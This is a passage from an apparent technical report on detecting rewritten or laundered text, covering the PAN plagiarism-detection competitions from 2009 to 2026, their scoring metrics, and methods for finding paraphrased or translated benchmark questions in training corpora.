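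The good result for n-gram overlap also suggests that the rewriting in this collection was fairly mild. For a measure based on four-word runs, the best threshold on the training pairs was only about 4% of the suspicious document's words, and even that little shared wording was enough to identify most reuse. The PAN organisers write in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that simple embedding similarity could find the replaced paragraphs relatively easily, and that the 2025 set-up lacked realism. An auditor therefore can't infer from an F1 of 0.94 on these pairs how well the method would work on an article turned into lyrics or word problems.

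Averaging only the largest gains raised F1 by less than 0.02 with each of the three models and slightly lowered the AUC with Llama. Most of these papers contained a lot of reuse, so they were a poor test of whether this averaging helps on a document with one short reused passage.

### News about the same event

Guo and colleagues tested whether a shared subject alone could trigger the method, using 8,000 pairs of news articles built from a collection that groups articles by event. They treated every pair as independent and used 6,400 for training and 1,600 for testing. A method that distinguishes reuse from a shared subject should flag few of these pairs.

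The plain average gain flagged 63% of the test pairs, not much better than BM25 at 71%. In the Marren example, an independent account of the winter also produces a large average gain, because it makes "March" and "thaw" easier to predict. The distribution of gains across the words is more informative than their average. With the original, five of the seven words have a positive gain and the median is 1.39, while with the independent account only three do and the median is 0.

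Guo and colleagues use this idea in two ways. One method flags a pair if the share of tokens with a positive gain is high enough. The other is a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted combination of the mean gain, the median gain and the share of positive gains into a probability. The table compares both with the simpler methods, on the news pairs and on a test set of 1,359 pairs of scientific papers. The share of independent papers flagged is calculated from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report.

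| Method | F1 on papers | Independent paper pairs flagged | News pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.84 | 69% | 71% |
| Shared four-word runs | 0.90 | 34% | 32% |
| Average gain | 0.89 | 13% | 63% |
| Share of positive gains | 0.84 | 29% | 9% |
| Classifier | 0.83 | 41% | 0.125% |

The classifier flagged only two of the 1,600 news pairs. But it flagged about 41% of the independent pairs of scientific papers, three times as many as the average gain did, and missed 17% of the real reuse. Its F1 was 0.83, the same as flagging every pair of papers would give.

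The training data is a likely explanation. Guo and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,432 pairs of papers and 6,400 pairs of news articles. All 3,822 examples of reuse were pairs of papers, and every pair of news articles counted as independent. The classifier could therefore do well by learning what gains typically look like in news, even if it learned nothing about reuse. It receives only three numbers for each pair, and none of them directly gives the genre. But genre may well affect them, since news reports share a few names with each other, while scientific papers in the same field share terminology and notation throughout.

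If the classifier had learned a general difference between reuse and a shared subject, it should also have cleared most of the independent papers, which the PAN organisers paired for their similar subjects. The gap between 41% and 0.125% suggests that much of its success came from recognising news. The test pairs covered different events from the training pairs but came from the same collection, so results on them don't rule this out.

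The labels may also be wrong. Nobody checked whether one article in a pair drew on the other, so Guo and colleagues call their figure a proxy for the false positive rate. Newspapers often reprint the same agency story, and Metales and colleagues linked 19% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The rate may be quite different in the collection Guo and colleagues used, but if even 5% of the 1,600 pairs contained copied text, a good detector would have flagged about 80. The training data also labelled any such copies as independent, which would have taught the classifier to ignore them.

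The share of positive gains is more promising, although the researchers chose its threshold on the same mixed training data. It is a single number, so it is less likely to overfit to news, and it reduced the flagged news pairs from 63% to 9%. However, a drastic rewrite may also concentrate the gains on a few words. For example, an arithmetic exercise about forty boats stuck in the ice for 11 weeks takes two numbers from the Marren article and little else, so its pattern of gains might look more like that of an independent text.

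A fairer test of the classifier would include reuse in both genres. Researchers could train it on scientific papers alone, then run it on news rewrites made by language models and on independent reports of the same events. Metales and colleagues have both kinds of text, including 100 independent reports they labelled by hand.

### Limits of the evidence

Guo and colleagues state that a positive gain doesn't prove that one text came from another. Shared subject matter, names, terminology, style or organisation can also make a document easier to predict. An examiner can interpret a gain only by comparing it with the gains from other sources on the same subject, just as an auditor compares a text's loss with the losses of reference texts.

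The gain also depends on the model, because it measures how much the source adds to what that model could already predict. A frozen model that had trained on the Marren article might expect "forty" without seeing the source, which would make the gain smaller. Famous texts may therefore produce less evidence than obscure ones. This familiarity interferes with a comparison of two documents, but it is what a membership test is meant to detect in a suspect model.

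The two scoring runs must use the same model and score exactly the same tokens, differing only in whether the source is present. Even then, the formatting and position of the source may affect the probabilities. The source and the suspicious document must also fit together in the model's context window. For the 2026 PAN task, Guo and colleagues shortened long sources by keeping the sections that shared the most words with the suspicious document. This could discard the source of a thoroughly reworded passage before scoring.

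The token-by-token gains may also give a false sense of precision. They add up exactly to the document's score, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether high gains correctly identify the reused passages. An auditor who showed a court a page with the high-gain words highlighted would be going beyond the evidence from their study.

Finally, computing the gain requires running a model with billions of parameters on every pair of documents, whereas a program computes an embedding or a fingerprint only once for each document. Guo and colleagues therefore applied the gain to only 1,000 candidates for each suspicious document in the 2026 task, after faster methods had searched the collection. They tested it mainly on English scientific papers. A multilingual model could presumably use a German source to predict its English translation, but they did not test translated text.

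## What the PAN competitions measured from 2009 to 2026

Most of the detectors described so far competed at PAN, whose organisers ran plagiarism detection tasks from 2009 to 2015 and again in 2025 and 2026. The results are the longest record of the amount of disguised reuse that programs can find, but they depend heavily on how the organisers made the test documents.

### Planting the reuse

In a real collection nobody knows every copied passage, so nobody can count what a detector missed. The organisers therefore plant copied passages themselves. They take a passage from a source document, disguise it, insert it into a suspicious document and record where it begins and ends in both. Other suspicious documents contain no planted passages, so anything a detector reports there is a false alarm.

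The first competition had two subtasks, as Potthast, Stein and colleagues explain in *Overview of the 1st International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*. External detection compares a suspicious document with possible sources. Intrinsic detection looks for changes in writing style within the suspicious document alone.

For external detection, the organisers expected entrants to search the collection for likely sources and then compare each suspicious document closely with those. Most entrants instead compared every suspicious document with every source, which is possible with tens of thousands of documents but not with the web. In 2012 the organisers therefore made source retrieval and text alignment separate tasks. For retrieval, they gave each program a search engine covering about a billion web pages.

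### Precision, recall and granularity

An alignment program can mark half of a passage, mark too much, or report one passage in several pieces. Potthast, Hagen and colleagues (2014), in *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, measure each of these errors in characters:

- Recall is the share of a planted passage's characters that the program marked, averaged over all planted passages.
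- Precision is the share of a report's characters that belong to planted passages, averaged over all reports.
- Granularity is the average number of reports for each passage that the program detected at all.

Plagdet combines them, using the F1 score of precision and recall:

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

Suppose a document contains two reused passages, one of 1,000 characters and one of 200. A program makes two reports. The first covers 500 characters, all inside the long passage. The second covers 400 characters, 300 of them in a different part of that passage. The program misses the short passage. For simplicity, this example counts characters only in the suspicious document, but the competition also counts those in the source.

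- Precision is (500/500 + 300/400) / 2 = 0.875.
- Recall is (800/1,000 + 0/200) / 2 = 0.40.
- F1 is 2 × 0.875 × 0.40 / (0.875 + 0.40) = 0.55.
- Granularity is 2, because the program reported its one detected passage in two pieces.
- Plagdet is 0.55 / log₂ 3 = 0.55 / 1.585 = 0.35.

If the program had joined the two reports, its granularity would be 1 and its plagdet 0.55. These averages are macro-averages, which give a short passage as much weight as a long one. A micro-average pools all the characters, so recall becomes 800/1,200, or 0.67, and precision 800/900, or 0.89. The two separate reports then have a plagdet of 0.48, so scores computed with different averages aren't comparable.

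The granularity penalty suits an examiner who wants to read a whole passage rather than fragments. An auditor may only want to know whether a document deserves a closer look. In 2014 the organisers added a measure for this purpose. It counts a pair of documents as found if the program detected at least half of one planted passage without marking too much else. The ranking changed little, though the program by Glinos, fourth among the 2014 entrants on plagdet, tied for first on the new measure.

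### Exact copies, random edits, back-translations and summaries

The organisers kept the submitted programs and reran them, so entries from 2012, 2013 and 2014 have scores on the same test data. The table gives plagdet for the best program of each year, named after its lead developer, and for two others that did well on summaries.

| Program | Exact copy | Random edits | Back-translation | Summary | All |
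|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Glinos, 2014 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Kong, 2012 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Rodríguez Torrejón, 2013 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Suchomel, 2013 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The simple baseline program beat the 2014 winner on exact copies but found almost nothing once the wording changed, so the disguised passages are a better test of a detector. The 2014 scores may be inflated because the test data had been public since the previous year.

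*Overview of the 5th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2013) describes how the organisers made these disguises. Except for the summaries, the organisers built each suspicious document by joining passages from 5 to 75 web pages on one topic in random order. This keeps the subject constant, so a detector can't find a planted passage from a change of topic alone. But the result is a string of excerpts rather than a realistic essay.

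The random edits are the least realistic disguise, since the organisers describe the resulting passages as unreadable. These edits test whether a program can recognise a jumble of words. Back-translation produces ordinary prose, but a single translation service returned the text almost unchanged, so the organisers sent each passage through three services and up to three intermediate languages.

The summaries condense newspaper articles into about 100 words. People wrote them for a different research project and had no reason to hide anything. Names shared with the source would have made these cases easy to spot, so the organisers also took unrelated news articles and replaced some of the names in them with names from the source. Nearly 1,900 documents contain these decoys and no reuse.

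The decoys fooled few of the better programs. For example, 96% of what Glinos's program reported as summaries was correct. Glinos's and Sanchez-Perez's programs scored badly because they each missed more than half of the text. Suchomel's program had the highest recall, at only 56%. Glinos's program searched for clusters of a document's frequent topical words, which a summary tends to keep even when every sentence is rewritten.

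### Human paraphrase and translation

Online workers paraphrased passages to produce 4,000 cases for the 2010 collection, which also contains 64,558 artificial cases (Potthast, Stein and colleagues, 2010, *An evaluation framework for plagiarism detection*). The table gives the highest recall any program reached on each type of disguise in three successive test collections.

| Disguise | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
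|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Light random edits | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Heavy random edits | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Human paraphrase | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Machine translation | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Machine translation corrected by hand | – | 0.26 | – |

Human paraphrase was by far the hardest disguise to detect in 2010. In *Overview of the 2nd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2010) attributed this partly to the instructions, which asked workers to rewrite heavily. Passage length may also have mattered. No program found more than 40% of the text in passages of 50 to 150 words, while the best found 91% in passages of several thousand words. But the organisers had disguised long passages less, assuming that a plagiarist wouldn't spend much time on them, so these figures can't separate the effect of length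 from that of rewriting.

Part of the rise from 0.36 to 0.66 on human paraphrase came from an easier task. In 2011 a program had to find the source among thousands of documents, whereas in 2012 it received the right pair. An auditor can expect a result closer to 0.66 when they already suspect a particular document, and closer to 0.36 when they have to search for it.

The figures for heavy random edits mostly reflect changes to the collection. The best recall fell from 0.81 to 0.08 in one year even though entrants used improved versions of the same methods, so the organisers must have made the edits much heavier while keeping the same label.

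In the 2011 competition, translated plagiarism was much harder to detect when a person had corrected the machine translation, as Potthast, Eiselt and colleagues (2011) report in *Overview of the 3rd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*. The winning program had a plagdet of 0.92 on German and Spanish passages that a machine had translated into English, but 0.37 on passages that a person had then corrected. No other entrant scored above 0.15 on the corrected passages.

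The corrected passages made up only 1% of the collection, but that is around 600 cases, enough to make a drop this large credible. The drop supports the criticism by Gipp and colleagues that entrants succeeded by using much the same translator as the organisers. A translation by a current language model probably resembles the corrected passages more than the raw output of 2011, so the old scores on machine translation are weak evidence of how well such methods would work on a translated training corpus.

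### Essays written from web pages

The source retrieval task of 2012 to 2014 had the most realistic documents of the older competitions. The organisers hired 27 writers to produce 297 essays of about 5,700 words each. The writers searched a fixed copy of the web for material on a given topic and reused what they found, changing it as much as they thought necessary to escape automatic detection. Some barely changed it, while others paraphrased heavily and mixed text from several sources.

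Programs had to find the sources by sending queries to a search engine and downloading promising pages. In the 2014 evaluation, which used 99 of the essays, the program with the highest recall found 59% of the sources, but it downloaded about 5,200 pages for each essay, and only 1% of them were correct. The program with the best balance of recall and precision found 47% of the sources with about 12 downloads per essay, 60% of which were correct.

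Together, the 14 programs found 85% of the sources, far more than any single program, so different programs missed different sources. Potthast and colleagues criticised the entrants for limiting their downloads, because no later step can recover a source that the search missed. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because most programs sent their queries to the same search engine that the writers had used.

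### Papers paraphrased by language models, 2025

When the organisers revived the competition in 2025, they had language models do the rewriting. They paired each scientific paper with the most similar other paper in a collection from arXiv, an online archive. In about 54,000 of the 78,038 pairs, they replaced between 20% and 100% of one paper's paragraphs with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 paraphrased most of the passages, and a small model from Mistral did the rest.

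For 60% of the paragraphs, the instruction was simply to paraphrase for a professional audience. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that this changed technical passages too little, especially those with formulas, so for another 30% they asked for new sentence structures and as little shared wording as possible. For the last 10%, they also gave the model the preceding paragraph so that its text would fit the context. Almost every detector found less of the reuse as the instructions became more demanding.

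Four teams entered. The table gives micro-averaged results for their programs and for two baselines, one that uses Linq, the embedding model built for search, and a 2012 program that looks for overlapping runs of words.

| Program | Plagdet | Recall | Precision | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Best entry (averaged word vectors) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
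| Entry using E5 embeddings | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.21 |
| Entry using tf-idf and a BERT classifier | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Word matching from 2012 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 2.20 |

The organisers added the Linq baseline after the submissions were in, and it beat all of them. Word matching had a recall of only 8%, meaning it found 8% of the reused text. Guo and colleagues could still identify most pairs with reuse from shared four-word runs, because a few surviving phrases are enough to show that two papers are connected, even when most of the reused text goes undetected.

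The organisers then ran the same programs on an older PAN collection, and the order reversed. Word matching scored 0.29 and the Linq embeddings 0.17. The best entry could not run on the old data, and none of the other three entries scored above 0.08.

The old collection was probably PAN12, as the results table in the 2025 overview labels it, although the abstract describes it as data from the 2015 task. On the 2012 collection, Potthast and colleagues had reported a macro-averaged plagdet of 0.20 and a granularity of 2.27 for their baseline, close to the 0.22 and 2.38 that the word-matching program scored in 2025. The corresponding figures on the 2013 collection were 0.42 and 1.27.

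Most of the reversal between embeddings and word matching comes from granularity. The Linq baseline compares single paragraphs and never merges them, so it reported each old case in eight pieces on average. Its recall was 0.45, against 0.35 for word matching, and without the granularity penalty it would have been slightly ahead, with an F1 of 0.55 against 0.52. An auditor who only wants to know whether reuse is present could therefore prefer the embeddings. Granularity doesn't explain the results of the three entries that ran, because two of them found 3% or less of the reused text and the other found 10%. Their thresholds had been chosen on the new data.

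The collection also tests for false alarms on genuine paragraphs that a model has only polished, as when a researcher uses a chatbot to improve their own English. About 19,000 pairs contain such paragraphs and no reuse. All four teams' programs flagged a smaller share of these paragraphs than of the reused ones, but the gap was at most 20 percentage points, which is modest for a tool that might be used to accuse someone of plagiarism. Methods using embeddings from Llama or Qwen2 flagged the polished paragraphs more often than the reused ones.

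Linq's precision of 0.58 also depends on the way of averaging. If every reported passage counts equally, it falls to 0.45.

### Papers synthesised from several sources, 2026

After the 2025 competition, the organisers acknowledged that real plagiarists seldom start from a finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another. For 2026 they had language models write entire papers from two to four real ones, and asked entrants to find those sources among 100,000 scientific articles. Each paper's sources were related but not near-duplicates.

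To combine three papers, a model merged the first two into a draft, then merged that draft with the third. In each merge, it combined the two abstracts, cut the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a full paper from this short abstract and the two texts. Without the short abstract, models tended to write something like a survey of the sources instead of a paper with a single argument.

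With three sources, material from the last paper is rewritten once and material from the first two is rewritten twice. The organisers therefore gave the last source more weight in the score, with a relevance of 2 compared with 1 for each of the others.

The score is nDCG@10, which rewards a program for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. A document with relevance rel at position i contributes:

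(2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

A program's score is its total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. In a perfect ranking of three sources, the last source contributes 3 and the other two contribute 0.63 and 0.50, for a total of 4.13. A program that ranks the last source first and misses the others scores 3/4.13, or 0.73. A program that ranks the two earlier sources at the top and misses the last scores 1.63/4.13, or 0.39.

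The table gives results for the 200 papers in the main test and for a second set, in which a model wrote each paper in one step. Recall is the share of correct sources that appear in the first ten results. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct source, so it is 1 if a correct source always comes first.

| Method | Main: nDCG@10 | Main: recall | Main: MRR | One-step: nDCG@10 | One-step: recall | One-step: MRR |
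|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: words and meaning, by sentence | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.976 | – | – | – |
| BM25 by paragraph | 0.626 | 0.630 | 0.935 | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| BM25 and E5 embeddings | 0.585 | 0.612 | 0.876 | 0.690 | 0.774 | 0.767 |
| BM25 on whole papers | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.832 | 0.477 | 0.550 | 0.570 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.699 | 0.450 | 0.533 | 0.558 |
| Number matching | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.321 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

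Linq, the strongest method in 2025, did worse than BM25, which only weighs shared words. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the subject matter. Two thirds of the papers had sources in physics and almost a third in computer science, fields where much of the vocabulary has no synonyms. A model can rewrite every sentence about a particular type of superconductor, but it still has to name the material, and a long paper contains many such terms. Novels and news reports have fewer technical terms, so BM25 might do less well on them.

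Matching numbers alone did badly, even though numbers have no synonyms and the organisers had noticed that models rarely change them. This is probably because a value such as 0.5 or 100 appears in thousands of the 100,000 papers, while distinctive figures drop out when a model condenses several papers into one. The result suggests that numbers are unreliable as factual anchors unless the names and terms around them are also checked.

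The winning team searched with one sentence at a time. For each sentence, its program ranked papers both by BM25 and by the embeddings of their paragraphs, combined the two rankings, and added up the scores over all sentences. The team made 200 practice papers to compare query lengths, from one sentence to the whole document, and single sentences worked best. A query made from a whole paper mixes the vocabulary of all its sources, and the dominant source can crowd out the rest.

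Scores on individual papers show this crowding out. Most teams scored exactly 0.73 on many papers, which means they found the last of three sources and neither of the others. The winning team had no cluster at 0.73, so traces of the earlier sources had survived two rewrites and a more careful search could find them. Guo and colleagues later raised the score to 0.83 by applying their description-length gain to a shortlist of candidates.

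The main test is easier than it may seem because the organisers selected its papers. They got 898 usable papers from 1,000 sets of sources. They discarded the shortest and had two language models rate the rest on how many searchable clues each contained, whether more than one source was visible, and whether it was neither too easy nor too hard to trace. Another model used these ratings to choose 50 papers by each of the four models that had written them.

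This filtering removed papers that no longer had a recognizable connection to their sources, as well as papers that revealed their sources. Only one of the remaining 200 was missed by every method. It discusses digital health tools, while its sources are about generating videos from stories and about image recognition, so the model apparently invented its content. A score of 0.80 therefore describes only papers that a panel of models had already judged traceable. A developer who rewrites millions of web pages doesn't filter them this way, so the share that can't be traced is likely to be higher.

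The one-step papers come closer to this situation. The organisers gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, three full papers at a time and told it to write a new one. They removed only faulty outputs, which left 543 papers. The results come from a corrected version of the overview, because the data first used for this set contained invalid entries. The error did not affect the main test.

Most methods found a larger share of the sources in these papers than in the main test, but were less likely to rank a correct source first. The nDCG scores are harder to compare because all three sources now have equal weight. The results probably differed because the papers varied more in how much they used their sources. The model often used all three sources and rewrote each only once, which made them easier to find. In other cases it ignored some sources or made up the content, and nobody had filtered those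 papers out. The organisers doubt that all the papers still contain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. Rewritten text may keep too little of its source to identify it, so an auditor can't expect to trace every text, and a failure to find a match doesn't show that a developer never used the source.

### Results that depend on the corpus

Detectors tend to do best on the data their developers tuned them on. The 2013 winner had a plagdet of 0.82 on that year's test data but 0.67 on the previous year's, well behind two programs from 2012. The winner of 2009 entered again in 2010 almost unchanged and came fourth. In 2025, the thresholds that worked on scientific papers were nearly useless on the older collection.

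Some programs also succeeded by exploiting traces of how the organisers had made the data. The best intrinsic detector of 2011 looked for words that were rare in the rest of the document. It did well because the organisers had inserted passages from randomly chosen documents, which brought in vocabulary on other subjects. Potthast and colleagues doubted that it would work elsewhere. Training data that a model has rewritten in a uniform style might have its own traces, but an auditor couldn't assume they would be the same.

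Whether it works better to compare words or meaning also depends on the task. Embeddings did better in 2025, when a program had to mark whole paraphrased paragraphs in a given pair of papers. Word matching did better in 2026, when a program had to pick a source out of 100,000 papers, many of them on similar subjects. The results are compatible, since a paraphrased paragraph may keep too few words for a program to mark it, while the paper as a whole keeps enough rare terms to identify its source. The winner of 2026 used both words and meaning.

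Other findings recurred across different collections. Programs found nearly all exact copies in every year from 2010 to 2014. Until 2014, the better programs missed much more reuse than they wrongly reported, so a reported match was usually correct, but finding no match was weak evidence that a text was original. This changed with the use of embeddings in 2025, when several programs reported more false passages than true ones. Passages rewritten by people were harder to find than passages lightly edited by a program in all three collections that contained both, and heavy edits were always harder to find than light ones. Length had a less consistent effect. Long passages were the easiest to find in 2010, but in 2011 the winning program found only 9% of the text in long passages, compared with 21% in medium ones.

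## Searching a training corpus for rewritten text

An auditor who can read the training corpus can compare the original text with the suspected rewrite, so the methods of plagiarism research apply directly. Such auditors include anyone who downloads an open dataset, a developer checking its own data, and an expert whom a court or regulator has allowed to inspect a closed corpus.

The search has three steps:

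1. **Retrieval.** The auditor splits the article into passages and uses an index of words, an index of embeddings or both to fetch the documents closest to each passage, perhaps 1,000 in all.
2. **Closer comparison.** A slower method scores each fetched document against the article. It might be the description-length gain, or a language model acting as a judge.
3. **Alignment.** A program marks which passages correspond, so that a person can read them side by side.

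Later steps can only find sources that the first step retrieves. In the 2026 PAN task, the first step of Guo and colleagues' best system put 98.5% of the true sources among its first 1,000 results, out of about 87,000 papers. Greiner-Petter and colleagues report that the competition winner had 96% of them in its first 100. A corpus of a billion documents is more than 10,000 times larger, so many more documents could rank above the true sources, and an auditor should expect to miss more of them.

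Most research on such searches has been about finding benchmark test questions that have leaked into training data. Finding a leaked question that someone has reworded is nearly the same problem as finding a laundered article.

### Rephrased test questions in 2023

Developers first looked for leaked test questions in training data by checking for exact overlap. OpenAI counted 13 shared words in a row as a leak for GPT-3, and 50 shared characters in a row for GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that reworded questions easily get past such checks.

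They had a strong language model rephrase each test question, ran a detector such as n-gram overlap on the result, and asked for another version if the detector still found a match. In one question, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained models on the rephrased questions and tested them on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on rephrasings |
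|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama-2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama-2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

On HumanEval, the small model beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0. The same Llama model also reached 80.9 on MMLU after training on a Chinese translation of the benchmark. These results show how much a model can learn from rewritten text under favourable conditions. For MMLU, the models trained on the rephrased questions 16 times, whereas a rewritten web page might appear once among trillions of tokens.

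Yang and colleagues then compared ways of detecting the rephrasings. For three MMLU subjects, they mixed 100 pairs of a question and its rephrasing with 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects.

| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
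| Embedding search, then a language-model judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The last method uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each test question, then asks a model such as GPT-4 whether any of them is the same question. It did well on every subject, while embeddings alone needed a different threshold for each. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed rephrasings in sociology, and one of 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra.

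The scores for shared words are zero partly because the researchers kept rephrasing until an overlap check found nothing. Random pairs are also easy to reject, so the high scores are weak evidence about false matches between similar texts.

Yang and colleagues also used the judge to search public training sets. They found rephrased versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 problems in a sample of The Stack, a code collection, and 8.5% in a sample of RedPajama, a large pretraining corpus. CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained 12.8%. These leaks could have been unintentional, since a model that writes exercises can reproduce test problems it has seen.

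These rates don't measure copying, because some of the matching texts may have been written independently. One CodeAlpaca match is an exercise in adding the numbers from 1 to n, which any programming course might include. Another match, in a mathematics collection, asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. For a benchmark, the origin of such an item doesn't matter much, because the model has practised the question either way. But an article's owner who wants to show that a developer used it has to rule out that someone wrote the matching text independently.

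### False matches across a billion documents

Guo and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.125% of news pairs that it should presumably have cleared. If an auditor compared one article with a billion documents at that rate, the result would be:

1,000,000,000 × 0.00125 = 1,250,000 false matches

The true number of false matches could be quite different, because the rate rests on only two flagged pairs. That result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 0.015% and 0.45%, or 150,000 to 4.5 million false matches in a billion documents. The test pairs also covered the same events, while most of a billion documents have nothing to do with any one article and would be easier to rule out as matches.

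Retrieval removes most of these easy documents. If it leaves 1,000 candidates, the same rate gives 1.25 false matches per article. A publisher with 10,000 articles would still get 12,500 false matches. If the developer had rewritten 50 of the articles and the search found all 50, only about one flag in 250 would be correct. Even this estimate is optimistic, because retrieval picks the documents most similar to the article, which a classifier is more likely to flag by mistake.

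The publisher's search involves 10 million comparisons (10,000 articles × 1,000 candidates). To keep false matches to ten, the final test would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which is 1,250 times stricter than 0.125%. To show with 95% confidence that the test is this reliable, the researchers would need to run it on about three million independent pairs without a false alarm, because a run of n pairs with no false alarms shows only that the rate is below about 3/n.

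An auditor can make the test stricter by requiring several matching passages in one document. False matches in the same document aren't independent, though, because a document on the same subject tends to resemble the article in many places. If each of two passages matched falsely once in 1,000 times, both would therefore match falsely more often than once in a million. Requiring an unusual order of passages or a copied error would be a better way to make the test stricter.

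### Thresholds and judges

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measures how often a search for leaked questions is wrong. It covers 16 open collections with about 1.67 million mathematics problems and six benchmarks with 1,949 questions. A low-compute search by exact text, shared words and embeddings reduced the roughly 3.3 billion possible pairs to 21,796 candidates.

Two reviewers labelled 594 of the candidates without seeing any scores. The table shows how several removal rules did on three collections that Xin had set aside for the final test, and how many problems each rule would remove from all 16 collections.

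| Rule for removing a problem | Problems removed | Precision | Recall among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| Also if many word runs match | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| Also if embedding similarity is at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% |
| Also if embedding similarity is at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Cheap search, then a language-model judge | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

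No embedding threshold did well on both measures. In a separate check of individual problems, 52 of the 59 that the 0.80 threshold removed were really different problems. The judge did much better, but its recall was measured only on pairs that the initial search had already found, so a thorough rewrite that the search missed doesn't count as a miss.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a similar search that NVIDIA ran on its own fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. The program cuts each text into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, roughly 85 words, and compares them with the test questions by word runs and by embeddings. For each question, it sends about 20 of the best candidates to a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, if the embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or half of the question's word runs match. The judge classifies how the text relates to the question and rates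 from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the text. NVIDIA removed texts that the judge classed as leaks and rated 3 or higher.

Nobody knows every leak in real data, so the team tested the search on questions they had altered themselves, in 13 ways and at four strengths. The table gives the share of questions the search recovered for some of the alterations. Terminal-Bench consists of long descriptions of computing tasks, and GPQA of short multiple-choice science questions.

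| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | 97% | 93% |
| Translation by a language model | 95% | 79% |
| Only the middle part kept | 83% | 63% |
| Problem made more general | 74% | 65% |
| Words deleted | 67% | 55% |

Losing content hurt detection more than changing the wording did, so an owner may find a full paraphrase more easily than a summary or a short excerpt. Short texts were also harder to identify. On Terminal-Bench, the judge alone recovered 87.5% of the altered questions, while embeddings recovered 61% and word overlap 26%.

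The judge reported one false match among 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. At that rate, the publisher's 10 million comparisons would produce about 780 false matches, few enough for people to read. But the two test collections contained at most about 22,000 texts each, so few other texts could displace the altered questions from the candidates. The team acknowledge that the judge can't catch anything the initial search fails to select.

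In NVIDIA's real data, the search matched a quarter of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Some matches had a new final step, such as asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Eight benchmarks, most of them recent, had no matches.

Match counts from different searches aren't comparable because researchers define a match differently. Xin treats a problem with changed numbers as a different problem, while NVIDIA's judge can label it a leak if the same method solves both. Neither definition quite suits the owner of the original text, who needs to know whether the text in the corpus derives from it.

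### Translated text

Several of the MATH-500 problems in NVIDIA's data were Chinese translations, which share almost no word sequences with the English originals. Some benchmark chat prompts also appeared in other languages, including Japanese and Polish, sometimes with different numbers. In one puzzle about travelling a short distance, 500 metres had become 50. The embedding search can suggest translations as candidates if its model covers both languages, but NVIDIA's team credit the judge with nearly all the translations they recovered.

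Searches in several languages can also produce many false matches. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.41%) from one multilingual dataset, which they attribute mostly to false positives, but only 0.02% from another. An auditor needs to check a sample of matches by hand before treating a high match rate as evidence of copying.

Where possible, it is better to search the text before translating it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection translated into 36 languages. Its developers first compared the English source documents with the benchmarks, looking for shared runs of 8 to 13 words, because this kind of comparison can miss translated questions. Removing one English document also prevents 36 translated copies.

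If the developer kept the original texts, an auditor could find the owner's article among them with an exact search, then use the developer's records to identify the training texts made from it. NVIDIA keeps source information with its translations into Indian languages, which total about 2.83 trillion tokens. An auditor with such records wouldn't have to compare meanings, but a developer laundering data has a reason not to keep them.

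### Index size and passage length

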